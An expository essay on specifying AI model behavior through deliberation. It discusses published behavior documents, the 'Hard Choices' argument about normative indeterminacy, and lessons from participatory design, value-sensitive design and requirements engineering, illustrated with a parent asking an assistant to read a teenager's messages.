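# Value-sensitive design, participatory design and requirements engineering as precedents for specifying AI behavior by deliberation

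## Deliberative specification of AI and the three design traditions offered as models

Deliberative specification means deciding what an AI system should and should not do through reasoned discussion among the people it affects. It differs from the usual arrangement, in which a developer writes the rules alone, and from methods that tally people's existing preferences. Its advocates argue that deciding how an AI system should behave raises moral and political questions that engineering skill cannot answer. Three traditions developed methods for handling the same difficulty in earlier technologies: participatory design, which began in Nordic workplaces in the 1970s; value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in the United States from the 1990s; and requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering.

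### Behavior documents

A specification is a statement of what a system should and should not do, which people can use to judge its behavior. One line may be enough for a thermostat. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions on any subject and increasingly acts for its users, booking travel or paying bills. Nobody can list in advance every situation it will meet, so the companies that build such models publish behavior documents that describe how the model should behave.

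OpenAI has revised its document, the Model Spec, repeatedly since 2024. The edition of October 29, 2026, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* summarizes it, groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude on January 21, 2026. It runs to 84 pages, and its primary audience is Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. OpenAI writes mainly for people, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a public target that employees, users and policymakers can debate, and toward which the company trains and tests its models. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi writes that the Spec consists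 of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's text emphasizes character and virtue. Both documents describe an aim, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the new edition describes, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports.

Every instruction that reaches an OpenAI model has a level of authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists the levels from highest to lowest as root (rules that nobody can override in a conversation), system, developer, user and guideline. A higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one, and the later of two instructions at the same level takes precedence. The October 2026 edition applies this last rule to a user who tells ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*,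 the model should reply with a simple question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the same user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask.

That rule involves a moral choice, because it puts a person's present wish for dessert above their earlier request to be protected from that wish. One can defend this choice on the grounds that adults may change their minds, and that software that overrules them treats them as if they needed a guardian. One can also defend the opposite choice. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves in advance, at least by making an earlier instruction much harder to override. The rule would be worded the same way for a gambling deposit, where much more depends on the choice than with cake.

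Other rules affect people who are not in the conversation. In one of the new examples, a user wants a birthday invitation and has a friend, Leo, who recently stopped drinking. ChatGPT should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning Leo's sobriety. Most people would approve, probably including Leo, but he had no part in writing the rule. Most of the people who did have a part work at OpenAI. In March 2026 OpenAI described an open internal process in which any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and a cross-company group approves the result, with public comments as a further input. The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A behavior document is therefore a specification, but so far it is deliberative only to a small degree.

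### The argument of *Hard Choices*

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that, for a large class of questions, even a better-informed system could not work out the right rule for itself. Their argument rests on a distinction between two ways a norm can be unclear. Under normative uncertainty, the environment has features that the system does not yet know and must learn in order to behave well. Under normative indeterminacy, there is no prior standard or consensus for the system to learn.

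In one Model Spec example, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. It is unclear whether the user wants the restaurant to know about the allergy, so the model should ask, and the answer resolves the uncertainty. Asking does not resolve the fondant case, because the user will say yes and the dispute is about whether that yes should count.

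The opposing view treats both cases as gaps in the machine's knowledge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it in 2019 as three principles, which Dobbe and colleagues quote. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as far as possible; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them. The technical form of the idea is inverse reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, and searches for the behavior that scores highest. The inverse method starts from behavior *b* and infers the reward function *R* that would best explain it. In its Bayesian version the machine updates its beliefs by

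P(*R* | *b*) ∝ P(*b* | *R*) · P(*R*),

so that each observed choice shifts probability toward the reward functions under which a person would be likely to make it. The approach has a real attraction for safety. A machine that knows it may be wrong about *R* has a reason to ask questions and to accept correction, because a human objection is evidence. Nobody would need to write a rule about dessert. Over some months the system would find out whether this particular user is happier for having been stopped.

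The paper's practical objection to this is that behavior is often a poor source. The signals may be sparse, and collecting more of them may mean surveillance or give the system an incentive to manipulate the people it observes. The deeper objection is that the method assumes there is already a function to discover. Expected-utility theory starts from an axiom of completeness, which holds that for any two options, at least one is as good as the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang has described choices in which this fails. A career in law and a career in music may matter equally to someone without being equal in value. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would decide the choice, but it does not. Chang says that such options are on a par and calls the choice between them a hard choice. She was describing a single person's choices, and Dobbe and colleagues extend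 the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, where a hard choice becomes a political one. The paper also draws on the philosophy of vagueness, the study of words without sharp boundaries such as "heap", to explain why researchers use three different kinds of feedback: learned preferences, outright refusal and measures of equitable outcomes.

The paper defines indeterminacy as the absence of an agreed standard, which is a weaker condition than the absence of moral truth. Someone who believes the dessert question has a correct answer can still accept the argument, because designers have no accepted authority from which to copy that answer. A defender of preference learning could reply that the machine can learn what everybody wants and combine the results, but combining them requires a rule. The machine might follow the majority, weigh how strongly people feel,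 or give extra weight to those with most to lose, and it can't determine which rule to use from records of behavior. Utilitarians and voting theorists offer answers, but these are contested moral positions that somebody has to adopt on other people's behalf. Learning from behavior can therefore help a great deal once a standard exists, but it cannot supply the standard.

OpenAI has reached a similar view through practice. It writes that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success has objective criteria, as in mathematics, but that in ethics "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." If a model's only rule were to be helpful and safe, it would make all such decisions itself, and people would have no text to argue over.

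Dobbe and colleagues look for hard choices at four points in developing a system. They call these points practices rather than stages because a team has to return to each one as new conflicts appear.

In sociotechnical specification, the closest the process has to a first stage, the parties settle what the system is for, whose interests it serves, who will run it and how they will make decisions. Wider participation makes the outcome more legitimate but makes it harder to reach a feasible set of requirements. The paper recommends that teams resolve in advance only the disagreements that would stop the system from working, and leave the rest for stakeholders to interpret in light of their own concerns.

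Featurization is the choice of what the model can represent. A team may remove something people wanted to argue about by leaving a feature out, or shut off an objection by building one in. It may also have to give up some accuracy for a simpler model whose decisions people can inspect. Under the proposal, building nothing should remain an option where dissent persists. Featurization fits language models less well than the rest of the scheme does, because their developers choose training data rather than a list of features.

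Optimization fits the system to criteria of success. Here the paper distinguishes verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which checks how it behaves among the people and other systems around it. A self-driving car tuned in simulation may pass verification and still fail on the road, because the simulator contained patterns that real streets lack.

Integration, the fourth practice, concerns the system in use and what people can do when it fails them. The paper uses two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman, exit (the ability to leave) and voice (the ability to object and get an answer). A city might preserve exit by letting vulnerable groups opt out of its facial recognition system. Where leaving is unrealistic, as it has become for many users of social media, people depend more on voice.

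Dissent has a particular function in all four. The paper defines it as purposive feedback that lies "outside the distribution of previous inputs" and challenges the grounds of an existing consensus. A standard learning procedure tends to treat such input as an outlier and average it away. The paper draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who treats dissent in a democracy as information that a law needs amending or discarding, and recommends that developers open channels for dissent throughout development.

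The paper's boldest claim is that deliberation is the goal of AI safety as well as the procedure for reaching it. On this view, a shortcut to the same system would lose something, because a deployed system changes the lives around it and with them the meaning of "safe", so people need a lasting way to reopen the question. This is a good argument for keeping specifications open to challenge, but a weaker one for deliberation in particular. Indeterminacy shows that somebody must make a choice that data cannot make, but an election, a court, a bargain between organized parties or a company acting alone would also produce a decision. The paper describes its framework as conceptual, leaves its practical form to later work in particular domains, and reports no case in which a team used it and got a better system as a result.

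### Three traditions of design

Much of that practical form may already exist, since people have been trying to specify technology together for half a century.

Participatory design began in the 1970s, when Nordic trade unions, starting with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, joined with computer scientists to study the systems that employers were bringing into the workplace. The central question was who controls technology at work, since managers and their consultants had been choosing the machines without giving workers a say. The early projects produced study material for union members and helped unions negotiate agreements on new technology. From the 1980s, projects typically produced mock-ups and prototypes that workers and designers made together. The name now covers any design process that includes the people who will use a system or feel its effects. Dobbe and colleagues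 draw directly on this tradition, quoting some of its pioneers, who held that designers should neither hide political conflicts nor try to solve them, but should develop different designs and assess what each would mean for the people affected. They also report a recent worry from within the field that organizations increasingly adopt the form of participation without its substance.

Value-sensitive design dates from the 1990s and aims to account for human values in a principled way throughout the design process. It defines a value broadly, as something that matters in a person's life, but gives most attention to moral values. Friedman and her colleagues divide the work into three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats, using each to inform the others. In conceptual investigations, the team works out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean.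 In empirical investigations, it studies how people understand the values and act on them in practice. In technical investigations, it examines how the properties of a technology support or hinder a value, and how a different design might do better. In their work on web browsers around 2000, for example, the researchers broke informed consent into components such as disclosure, comprehension and voluntariness, and used these to assess how successive browsers handled cookies. They then built a tool for the Mozilla browser that made cookies visible as they arrived, and tried it out with users. The approach typically produces an analysis of stakeholders and values tied to specific features of a design. Stakeholders include both people who use a system and people who never use it but live with its effects, as Leo does with the invitation.

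Requirements engineering grew within software engineering from the 1970s, as developers found that a program could work exactly as its programmers intended and still be useless to the customer. By the early 1990s it had its own conferences. Practitioners work out what a system must do, and for whom. They find out what the people concerned need, negotiate between them, write down the outcome and check it. They typically produce a requirements document, a long list of statements such as "the system shall lock an account after five failed attempts to log in". Ideally each statement has a recorded source, so that a later reader can find out who wanted it, and a test that shows whether the finished system complies. The field has no founding commitment to democracy or ethics, and its stakeholders have often been those who pay for the system or sign the contract. It offers a discipline for turning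 conversations into statements that a tester can check, a step to which the other two traditions have given less attention.

### The steps of a deliberative specification

A group settling the dessert rule by deliberation would first have to decide who has a say. Users belong in the discussion, and perhaps so do their families, clinicians who treat eating disorders, and the shops that sell the cake. The participants would then have to identify the values at stake and give reasons why those values should bind anyone else. Few people know what they want from a system they have never used, so they would need to try mock-ups or early versions to discover requirements that interviews would not reveal. Some of these requirements would conflict, and the group would have to resolve the conflicts or find a way to live with them.

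An agreement to "respect the user's autonomy" is too vague to test, so someone has to turn it into requirements that a system can pass or fail. The developer must then get a trained model to follow them, which is harder than the task the older traditions usually faced, because their designers could program an agreed feature directly. The participants also need enough power over the result that the developer cannot ignore their input. Once the system is in use, they need a way to revise the requirements, for instance if users who asked to be protected from their own choices override that protection every time the system asks them to confirm.

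## Deciding who counts as a stakeholder

People absent from a deliberation cannot object to anything in it, so the choice of participants affects every later step. In an invented case, a parent tells an AI assistant that their 15-year-old has become withdrawn and sleeps badly, and asks for help reading the teenager's messages. The parent may want the slang in a few screenshots explained, or may want to get into a locked phone. The assistant's developer needs a rule for such requests and wants to write it with the people it will affect.

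### Stakeholder analysis in value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design has an explicit procedure for identifying stakeholders. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (2017), Friedman, Hendry and Borning call a technology's users direct stakeholders and the other people it affects indirect stakeholders. They advise designers to draw up a first list by reasoning about the technology, then correct it by studying actual people.

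In the invented case, the direct stakeholders are the parent and any company that has built a parenting app on the same model. The teenager is an indirect stakeholder, even though the messages are theirs. So are the friends who wrote the other half of the conversation and probably don't know that a parent is reading it. The indirect stakeholders also include the other parent, who may live elsewhere and disagree, and the teachers, counsellors and crisis-line staff whom a frightened parent might call.

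One person can belong to several groups, so each group needs a clear definition. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an urban planner who uses a simulation program to evaluate transport plans and also lives in the area where the city will carry them out. The teenager would likewise become a direct stakeholder by asking the same assistant how to keep a parent out of their phone.

Next, the designers write down how each group might gain or be harmed.

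| Stakeholder | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Parent (direct) | Learns in time that the child is in danger | Misreads a joke, or loses the child's trust |
| Company with a parenting app (direct) | Can sell a feature that parents want | Takes the blame if the feature puts a child at risk |
| Teenager (indirect) | Gets help with bullying, grooming or thoughts of suicide | Loses privacy, perhaps to the very person they fear |
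| Friends (indirect) | An adult notices that one of them is in trouble | An adult they never confided in reads their secrets |
| Other parent (indirect) | Hears of a problem they had missed | Finds private messages turning up in a custody dispute |
| Teachers, counsellors, crisis-line staff (indirect) | Learn of serious cases earlier | Spend time on false alarms |

A list like this could be very long. Friedman and colleagues suggest naming as many indirect groups as possible, then giving priority to people whom the technology affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups that it affects somewhat. By this standard the teenager comes first, the friends also qualify, and a phone maker whose support line receives a few more calls does not.

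Designers must also justify, by argument or evidence, including the groups they choose, and Friedman and colleagues consider the reasons for leaving groups out equally important. Suppose an adult stranger has been grooming the teenager. He has a great deal to lose if the parent reads the messages, so a rule that included everyone affected would include him. The team can exclude him on the grounds that his wish to stay hidden gives him no claim on the design, but that is a moral judgment made before the deliberation starts. Political theorists have long worried about the same circularity in voting, where someone must first decide who may vote on who may vote. Value-sensitive design doesn't remove the circularity, but it requires the team to make its reasons visible and asks designers to disclose their own backgrounds and values, so that outsiders can see who chose the stakeholders.

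Naming a group as a stakeholder does not ensure that its members can speak freely. A teenager who answers questions in front of the parent who pays for the phone will probably say little against monitoring. Friedman and colleagues recommend that designers make participation as safe as possible for people with less power, and that advocates speak for those who cannot represent themselves. Here that would mean interviewing teenagers without their parents and finding advocates for younger children.

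### The phone-monitoring and bus studies

In *Parenting from the Pocket*, Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues (2010) studied mobile technology that parents use to keep track of their teenagers, a case similar to the invented one. They first wrote value scenarios, short stories about the problems such technology might cause in use, and then interviewed 18 people, nine teenagers and their parents. Participants switched roles during the interviews. A parent would answer first as the parent of a teenager with the application, and then as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent had it. In the second role, another family could monitor the participant's own child.

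The answers differed significantly depending on whether the information concerned the teenager's inner state, such as mood, or something external, such as location; whether there was an emergency; and whether the system notified anyone. From this, Czeskis and colleagues derived the difficult technical goal of strongly protecting information about a teenager on ordinary days but releasing it immediately in an emergency. They also named the teenager's friends as stakeholders whom a parent might monitor without their knowledge.

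Switching roles is an easy way to get people to think about an absent party, and it suits situations where the same person may be on either side at different times, but people still have to imagine the other side's position. In *Parents' and Teens' Perspectives on Privacy In a Technology-Filled World*, Cranor, Durity and colleagues (2014) describe parents who made privacy decisions based on outdated assumptions or false analogies with the physical world. A parent who thinks of a group chat as a conversation overheard in the kitchen may not see what the friend loses. The sample of nine families also probably leaves out teenagers who are afraid of a parent, since they are unlikely to join a study with that parent. It is too small to show how common any opinion is, though it can reveal a group that the designers had forgotten.

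The other study concerns OneBusAway, an app that tells bus riders around Seattle when their bus will arrive. It already had more than 40,000 weekly users when its developers used value-sensitive design to decide what to build next. Watkins (2011), one of the developers, writes in her dissertation, *Using Technology to Revolutionize Public Transportation*, that before that they had relied almost entirely on their own experience as riders. The team divided the direct stakeholders, the riders, by age, gender, income, disability and what they carried, such as a bicycle or a stroller. The indirect stakeholders included people who did not ride the bus, local employers, elected officials and the transit agency's staff.

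The staff list included bus drivers, and considering them revealed drawbacks to two attractive ideas. Riders with wheelchairs or bicycles would like to know whether the next bus has room, but the driver might have to enter that information, which would take attention from the road. Riders would also like to see how punctual a route has been, but publishing this could expose each driver's record. Someone who asked only riders would have heard good reasons to build both tools. The analysis also found conflicts among riders. If passengers reported the available space themselves, some might falsely say the wheelchair places were taken, to stop a wheelchair user from boarding and slowing the bus.

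The team then interviewed drivers and surveyed 253 of them with help from their union. More than 90 percent were positive or neutral about giving riders real-time arrival information, and at least 60 percent supported each new application in the survey. The two least popular were a display of past performance, with 66 percent in favor, and a display of how full the bus was, with 61 percent. The team had correctly identified where drivers were more likely to disagree, but most drivers favored even the tools that had worried the team, which is a good reason to ask stakeholders for their views after listing them.

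The study also shows that a team can treat the groups on its list unequally. Some riders took part in person, through ten members of an advisory committee. For non-riders, the team used surveys that transit agencies had already conducted. The team consulted drivers only after the arrival information was public, and one survey question was whether they were surprised to learn that it was.

### Siding with the weaker party, or ranking by importance

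Researchers in the early Scandinavian projects sided with organized workers, rather than starting from a neutral list of stakeholders, because they saw a basic conflict of interest between labor and employers. As Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994) recount in *User Participation*, they believed that they had a duty to support people with less power and fewer resources, and that researchers who failed to choose a side often helped the powerful without noticing. For the parent's request, the same rule would have the developer start from the teenager's position and would prevent the paying customer from setting the terms.

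Siding with a weaker group can also hide people who are weaker still. In the UTOPIA project (1981–1984), Scandinavian researchers designed computer tools for assembling newspaper pages with the Nordic Graphical Union, whose members were skilled graphical workers. Newspapers also employed perforator typists, women who keyed in text that journalists had written on typewriters. Their jobs would last only until journalists got their own computers. Two researchers argued in 1983 that the new technology could help the typists take over some of the graphical workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it hard to see any effect of this idea in the work agreements the project approved. In their judgment, UTOPIA continued a long history of supporting graphical workers at the expense of women and unskilled men.

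The graphical workers were weaker than the newspaper owners but stronger than the typists, so once the researchers had sided with the graphical workers, the rule "side with the weaker party" gave them no reason to look further. Bjerknes and Bratteteig apply the same criticism to the Florence project, their own work with hospital nurses between 1984 and 1987. Because nurses share a ward with other occupations, the project group came to include doctors and nursing assistants, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig still conclude that the project's focus on one profession kept it from supporting democracy in the whole workplace. In the invented case, siding with the teenager could mean overlooking the friends, as siding with the graphical workers meant overlooking the typists. Teenagers' interests may also conflict, as when one is bullying another in the messages.

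Requirements engineers usually rank stakeholders by their importance to the project, often using a grid that plots each party's power over the project against its interest in the outcome. The team works closely with those who score high on both and does little more than inform the rest. This is sensible in that time is short and an impatient sponsor can cancel the project, but it leaves out people who will bear the consequences and have no power over the project. Makers of parental-control apps, for example, generally treat parents as the primary stakeholders, and their products tend to emphasize restriction and monitoring. If a privacy law gave teenagers the right to sue, they would rank higher, even though the harm to them would be the same.

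For the parent's request, the value-sensitive list is the best of these starting points because it is the only one that would reliably include the friends. But being listed gives nobody a right to be heard, so the designers could list the friends and then ignore them.

### General-purpose models and the layered proposal

UTOPIA overlooked the typists, but anyone who had walked around a newspaper building could have found them. OpenAI, by contrast, cites 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A panel of 1,000 people, about the size of the sample in Anthropic's public-input experiment, would have one member for every 1.2 million users. That ratio matters little if the panel is chosen at random, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. But the panel would include few people from small groups. If one user in 500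 had grown up with a violent parent who searched their phone, it would include about two such people. A sample of users would also miss people who are affected by the AI but don't use it.

A more basic difficulty is that stakeholder analysis starts from what a technology is for, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that this puts a "participatory ceiling" on what affected people can achieve by trying to directly shape a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. They reviewed attempts to involve outsiders in developing these models and ranked them by how much power participants had, from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. The usual training method, in which paid raters compare pairs of answers, ranked as consultation in every respect.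 Projects in which the public helped write rules reached inclusion in their goals and choice of participants, but those participants still had little say over whether a company built the model, what other data it used or where it was deployed.

Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. First, a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. Second, participatory methods draw on what people know about their own surroundings, whereas a general model is supposed to work everywhere. A high-school teacher can say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in their classroom, but has much less relevant knowledge for deciding whether a language model should put "being respectful" above "conveying clear intentions".

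The proposal would move most participation closer to actual uses. It has three layers, named after the parts of a floor. The "foundation" is the base model. Above it is a "subfloor" for one domain, such as clinical care or journalism, where affected groups develop shared data, adapted models, audits and rules. Nonprofits, local governments or unions could own the subfloor, making it less dependent on the model's developer. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place, where people can decide whether they want the tool at all.

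One of the paper's examples is software that transcribes doctor-patient conversations and summarizes them for the medical record. Patient organizations would pool recordings of the dialects and accents in their communities. An organization in a predominantly Black community might contribute recordings of African American Language, and ask Black midwives which harms in maternal care the audits should look for. The pooled recordings would be used to adapt and test a shared speech model, because a single clinic would often have too little data to do this. Each hospital would then discuss with its own patients and staff whether to use the software. Organizations in the middle layer could also put pressure on the base model's developer. Individual writers have little leverage over a company that trains on their work, but a media union such as the NewsGuild could negotiate a license for many of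 them.

This makes the stakeholder list manageable again, because a domain suggests who belongs on it. The evidence that it would work in practice is thin. The paper's case studies are hypothetical, though the researchers discussed each with an expert in the field and offer them for testing. Experience in medicine suggests that a narrow setting does not by itself get stakeholders involved. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) examines AI systems that record the emergency treatment of children. Few people are around the bed, yet clinicians, parents and patients remain largely absent from the design and governance of these systems. De Masi and colleagues also cite a review of value-sensitive design for AI in healthcare that screened 819 articles and found nine that engaged meaningfully with the approach. They count the child's future self as a further stakeholder, one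 nobody in the room would notice, because years later the child may discover that the footage exists and that developers used it to train an algorithm.

The layers also do not determine who speaks for a domain. If a union hosts the subfloor, the group may overlook people the union does not represent, as the UTOPIA project did. For family life, the organizers would have to keep parents' associations from speaking for teenagers.

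Such a group might include teenagers, parents, youth workers and specialists in domestic violence, and a parenting app built on its work could adopt its rules. But the parent in the invented case typed the request into a general assistant, with no app or subfloor in between. The developer could solve part of this by making the group's rules the family privacy section of its behavior document. It could still reject them, however, and that power is the first of the two causes Suresh and colleagues give for the ceiling. The model would also have to recognize when the rules applied, but a parent who pastes in a screenshot and asks what the slang means may never mention having a child.

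## Identifying values and justifying them

Suppose the developer has gathered teenagers, parents and specialists to write the rule for the parent's request. They have to identify which values the request affects and justify why those values should govern what the assistant does. The justification needs a different kind of evidence. Interviews might show that nine in ten parents put safety before privacy, but not that those parents are right. Value-sensitive design has many methods for finding values, but some critics think these methods miss values that matter locally, and others think the methods cannot justify the values they find.

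### Methods for finding values

Designers can start from the benefits and harms they have listed for each group and ask which value each one affects. Friedman and colleagues note that the value is sometimes obvious, as when the harm is an invasion of privacy. Other cases take more thought. Companionship, a benefit of some robots, involves psychological welfare, but it may also raise questions of accountability, identity and whether the robot counts as a moral person. In the parent's case, one harm was that an adult would read secrets the teenager's friends had never shared with that adult. This affects the friends' privacy and their trust in the teenager.

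Designers can also consult a published list of values that technology often affects. An early version recommended 12, including human welfare, ownership, autonomy and privacy, according to *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (Liao and Muller, 2019). Friedman and colleagues think a list helps a team find important values quickly and makes values easier to raise in a workplace where nobody has discussed them before. They also warn that people can misuse a list to favor its values over others that matter as much, and that any list is incomplete. For example, the 12 don't include loyalty to a friend, which a teenager might mention first.

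The main way to correct a list of values is to interview people. The interviewer describes a feature, asks whether it is "all right or not all right", and then asks why. The second question matters more for deliberation. One parent may say that reading a child's messages is all right because the parent pays for the phone, and another because the child could be in danger. They agree about the feature, but the first reason would allow reading every message, while the second would allow it only in emergencies. The interviewer can explore a conflict by describing two people who hold opposite views for different reasons and asking which one the participant resembles.

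Almost everyone will say that privacy matters, so it is more useful to ask questions that vary one thing at a time and find the point at which people begin to object. In a study of online public records, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, then by city, zip code, neighborhood, home address and name. An interviewer could do the same with the teenager's phone, asking first about the number of messages sent that week, then the names of the contacts, a summary of the teenager's mood and finally the full text.

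Interviews work less well for technology that people have never used, so designers also write value scenarios, as the researchers in the phone-monitoring study did. These are stories that follow a technology until it is widespread and affects people who never chose it. In another project, homeless young people wrote their own stories about mobile phones and safety, and marked on a local map the places they thought were safe or unsafe for homeless young people. Writing the stories gives participants some control over which dangers the designers consider.

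Drawings can show that people mean different things by the same word. When researchers asked web users to draw a secure connection, one person drew encrypted information crossing the network, and another drew a box around a particular place on the web. Both might say they value security, but they would expect different things to be protected.

Liao and Muller, who worked at IBM, adapted the story method to AI by leaving the story unfinished. In one example, two parents returning to work order a robot nanny from a website. They copy the settings their friends chose, then start to change them and consider options such as personality, skin color and gender. The story stops there, and the participant writes what the parents choose. The researchers tried this and other formats with six volunteers and in a short group workshop, and found interviews effective for drawing out the reasons behind a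 choice. The sample is too small to show how often the method reveals something new, but the method takes little enough effort that a developer could use it before writing a rule.

The Envisioning Cards are a set of 32 prompts for teams that lack the time or training for a full study. They cover stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (how things change when use becomes widespread). Each card has a picture and a short exercise. One deals with reappropriation, the use of a technology for something its designers did not intend. In the parent's case, that card might lead someone to point out that a jealous husband could use the same help to read his wife's messages. Designers can also introduce a card halfway through a session. In a project on phones and safety, homeless young people, service providers and police officers received such prompts while designing together, to make them reconsider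 what they had made.

The researchers then sort the answers using a coding manual, which gives each category a name, a definition and usually up to three sample answers. They derive the categories partly from the answers and partly from their own analysis of the subject. The manual for a study of webcams overlooking a public plaza was 36 pages long. Its privacy category included the objection that nobody needs to know what the camera shows, and its property category included the argument that the university owns the land. The property category also included a remark by someone who felt a property right in their own image, though another researcher might have classed that remark as privacy. Publishing the manual allows outsiders to challenge such decisions. Researchers can use coding to find out which reasons people give, but not whether those reasons are good.

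### Three sources of values in UrbanSim

Designers have values too, and may build them into a system without noticing. Friedman and colleagues therefore recommend distinguishing three sets of values: those the project has explicitly agreed to support, those the designers hold personally, and those of the stakeholders. Their main example is UrbanSim, a simulation that projects how an urban area will develop over 20 years or more under different transport and land-use policies. Route Fifty (2003) reported that its developers at the University of Washington applied an early version to Honolulu in 1996, and that officials in Salt Lake City were using a later one by 2003.

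People disagree strongly about such policies. In *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, Borning, Friedman and Kahn give equity, environmental protection, economic expansion and property rights as examples of what citizens care about. The designers leaned toward protecting the environment, but they had committed to representing different positions, so they had to treat economic development as even-handedly as the environment. They scheduled regular design reviews to check that they were keeping this commitment.

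The reviews mattered because a simulation can mislead people even when all its numbers are correct. UrbanSim reports its results through indicators, figures that describe some aspect of the projected city. If a team offered six accurate indicators of pollution and one accurate indicator of employment, the public debate would still tilt toward the environment.

In *Informing public deliberation* (2005), Borning, Friedman and colleagues describe designing the indicators for people with fundamental disagreements. They wanted the system as a whole to be fair but also to present a range of advocacy positions, because people use indicators to argue for something. They drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that an agreement is legitimate if people reach it through a discussion in which they can question each other's claims, and not through pressure or deception. A citizen who doubts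 a figure must therefore be able to find out what it means and where it came from, so they made the documentation easy to reach from the indicators.

*Value Sensitive Design*, an overview, lists UrbanSim's project values as fairness, accountability and support for the democratic process. Unlike the stakeholders' values, these are justified by the system's public role, so one can defend them without counting how many residents share them. A public authority will use the simulation to make decisions that bind people who disagree, and those people have a claim to an even-handed tool whether or not most of them asked for one.

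A developer could separate the three sets of values for the parent's request. Its employees may personally dislike parental monitoring, the parent cares about safety, and the teenager cares about privacy. The project value might be the child's welfare. But Friedman and colleagues say project values may come from a principled analysis that the parties negotiate in public, or may be tied to the source of funding. In a company, the tie to funding could make revenue a project value. It could also make the company's own protection one, as in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec. Separating the sources of values makes such a goal visible, so people can argue about whether it belongs.

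UrbanSim also allowed a kind of fairness that an AI assistant often can't offer. It could show indicators chosen by environmentalists beside indicators chosen by builders and leave the decision to elected officials. An assistant can likewise describe several views of parental monitoring if the parent asks whether it is right. But if the parent asks for help getting into the child's locked phone, the assistant has to help or refuse, and either response favors one side.

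### Local values and the claim to universality

*Values as Lived Experience* (Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche, 2009) criticized value-sensitive design for its classification of values and for having designers begin with it. Designers who start with categories tend to fit what people tell them into those categories and may overlook values that people express in local terms. The paper recommended engaging with people's own circumstances and used three field studies to show how.

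This problem could easily arise with the teenager's messages. Suppose a 15-year-old tells an interviewer that showing a parent the group chat would be "snitching". A researcher using the standard list might record this as a privacy concern, and the developer might then hide the friends' names. But the teenager was talking about betraying a friend, and showing the chat would still be a betrayal with the names hidden.

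Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next steps for value sensitive design*, argued that the approach discouraged adoption by claiming too much. Borning had used the approach himself in his work on UrbanSim. The early theory held that some values are universal, although cultures express them differently. Borning and Muller wanted to temper that claim and put lists of values in context. They also asked researchers to give participants more of a voice in publications and to make their own voice easier to recognize. A sentence such as "stakeholders valued privacy" can leave unclear who said so, what the interviewer had asked, and who decided that the answer was about privacy. Liao and Muller later summarized one part of the critique as a concern about bias toward Western, liberal and civic values.

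Friedman and colleagues have since accepted much of this. They cite Borning and Muller when discussing the dangers of lists and when advising researchers to describe their own backgrounds. They quote, as a model, a team that worked in Rwanda on recorded interviews about the tribunal for the 1994 genocide. The team stated which members came from universities in the United States and Canada and which were Rwandan counselors and interpreters. It also stated that its work was independent of the Rwandan government and the United Nations. Readers can use these details to judge what the interviewees might have felt unable to tell the team.

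The reply answers most of the objection about local values, since interviews, drawings and stories written by participants can reveal values that are not on any list. But designers still influence which values a project studies. In the project with homeless young people, the researchers chose at the outset to focus on safety. The young people could explain what safety meant to them, but they might have preferred a project about being treated with respect or finding work.

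The claim that these values are universal also persists in practice. For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024), Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues held four online workshops in 2023 with 17 early-career AI researchers and introduced the list to them as "universal values". The participants matched these values to cards from a toolkit that Nokia had made for AI developers, first alone and then in discussion until they agreed. Sadek and colleagues found that the values aligned closely with those common in responsible AI, such as fairness and transparency. This suggests that the two professional vocabularies overlap, which is useful when designing a toolkit. But the participants were all between 22 and 32 and knew how to build AI systems, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether people in other places and occupations would choose the same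 words.

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, apply the objection about local values to the training of language models. Developers usually train a second model on paid annotators' comparisons of answers and use its scores to adjust the language model. Arzberger and colleagues argue that this method records too little about who the annotators are and what situation they had in mind. An annotator's click records which answer they preferred but not their reasons, which a value-sensitive interview would collect.

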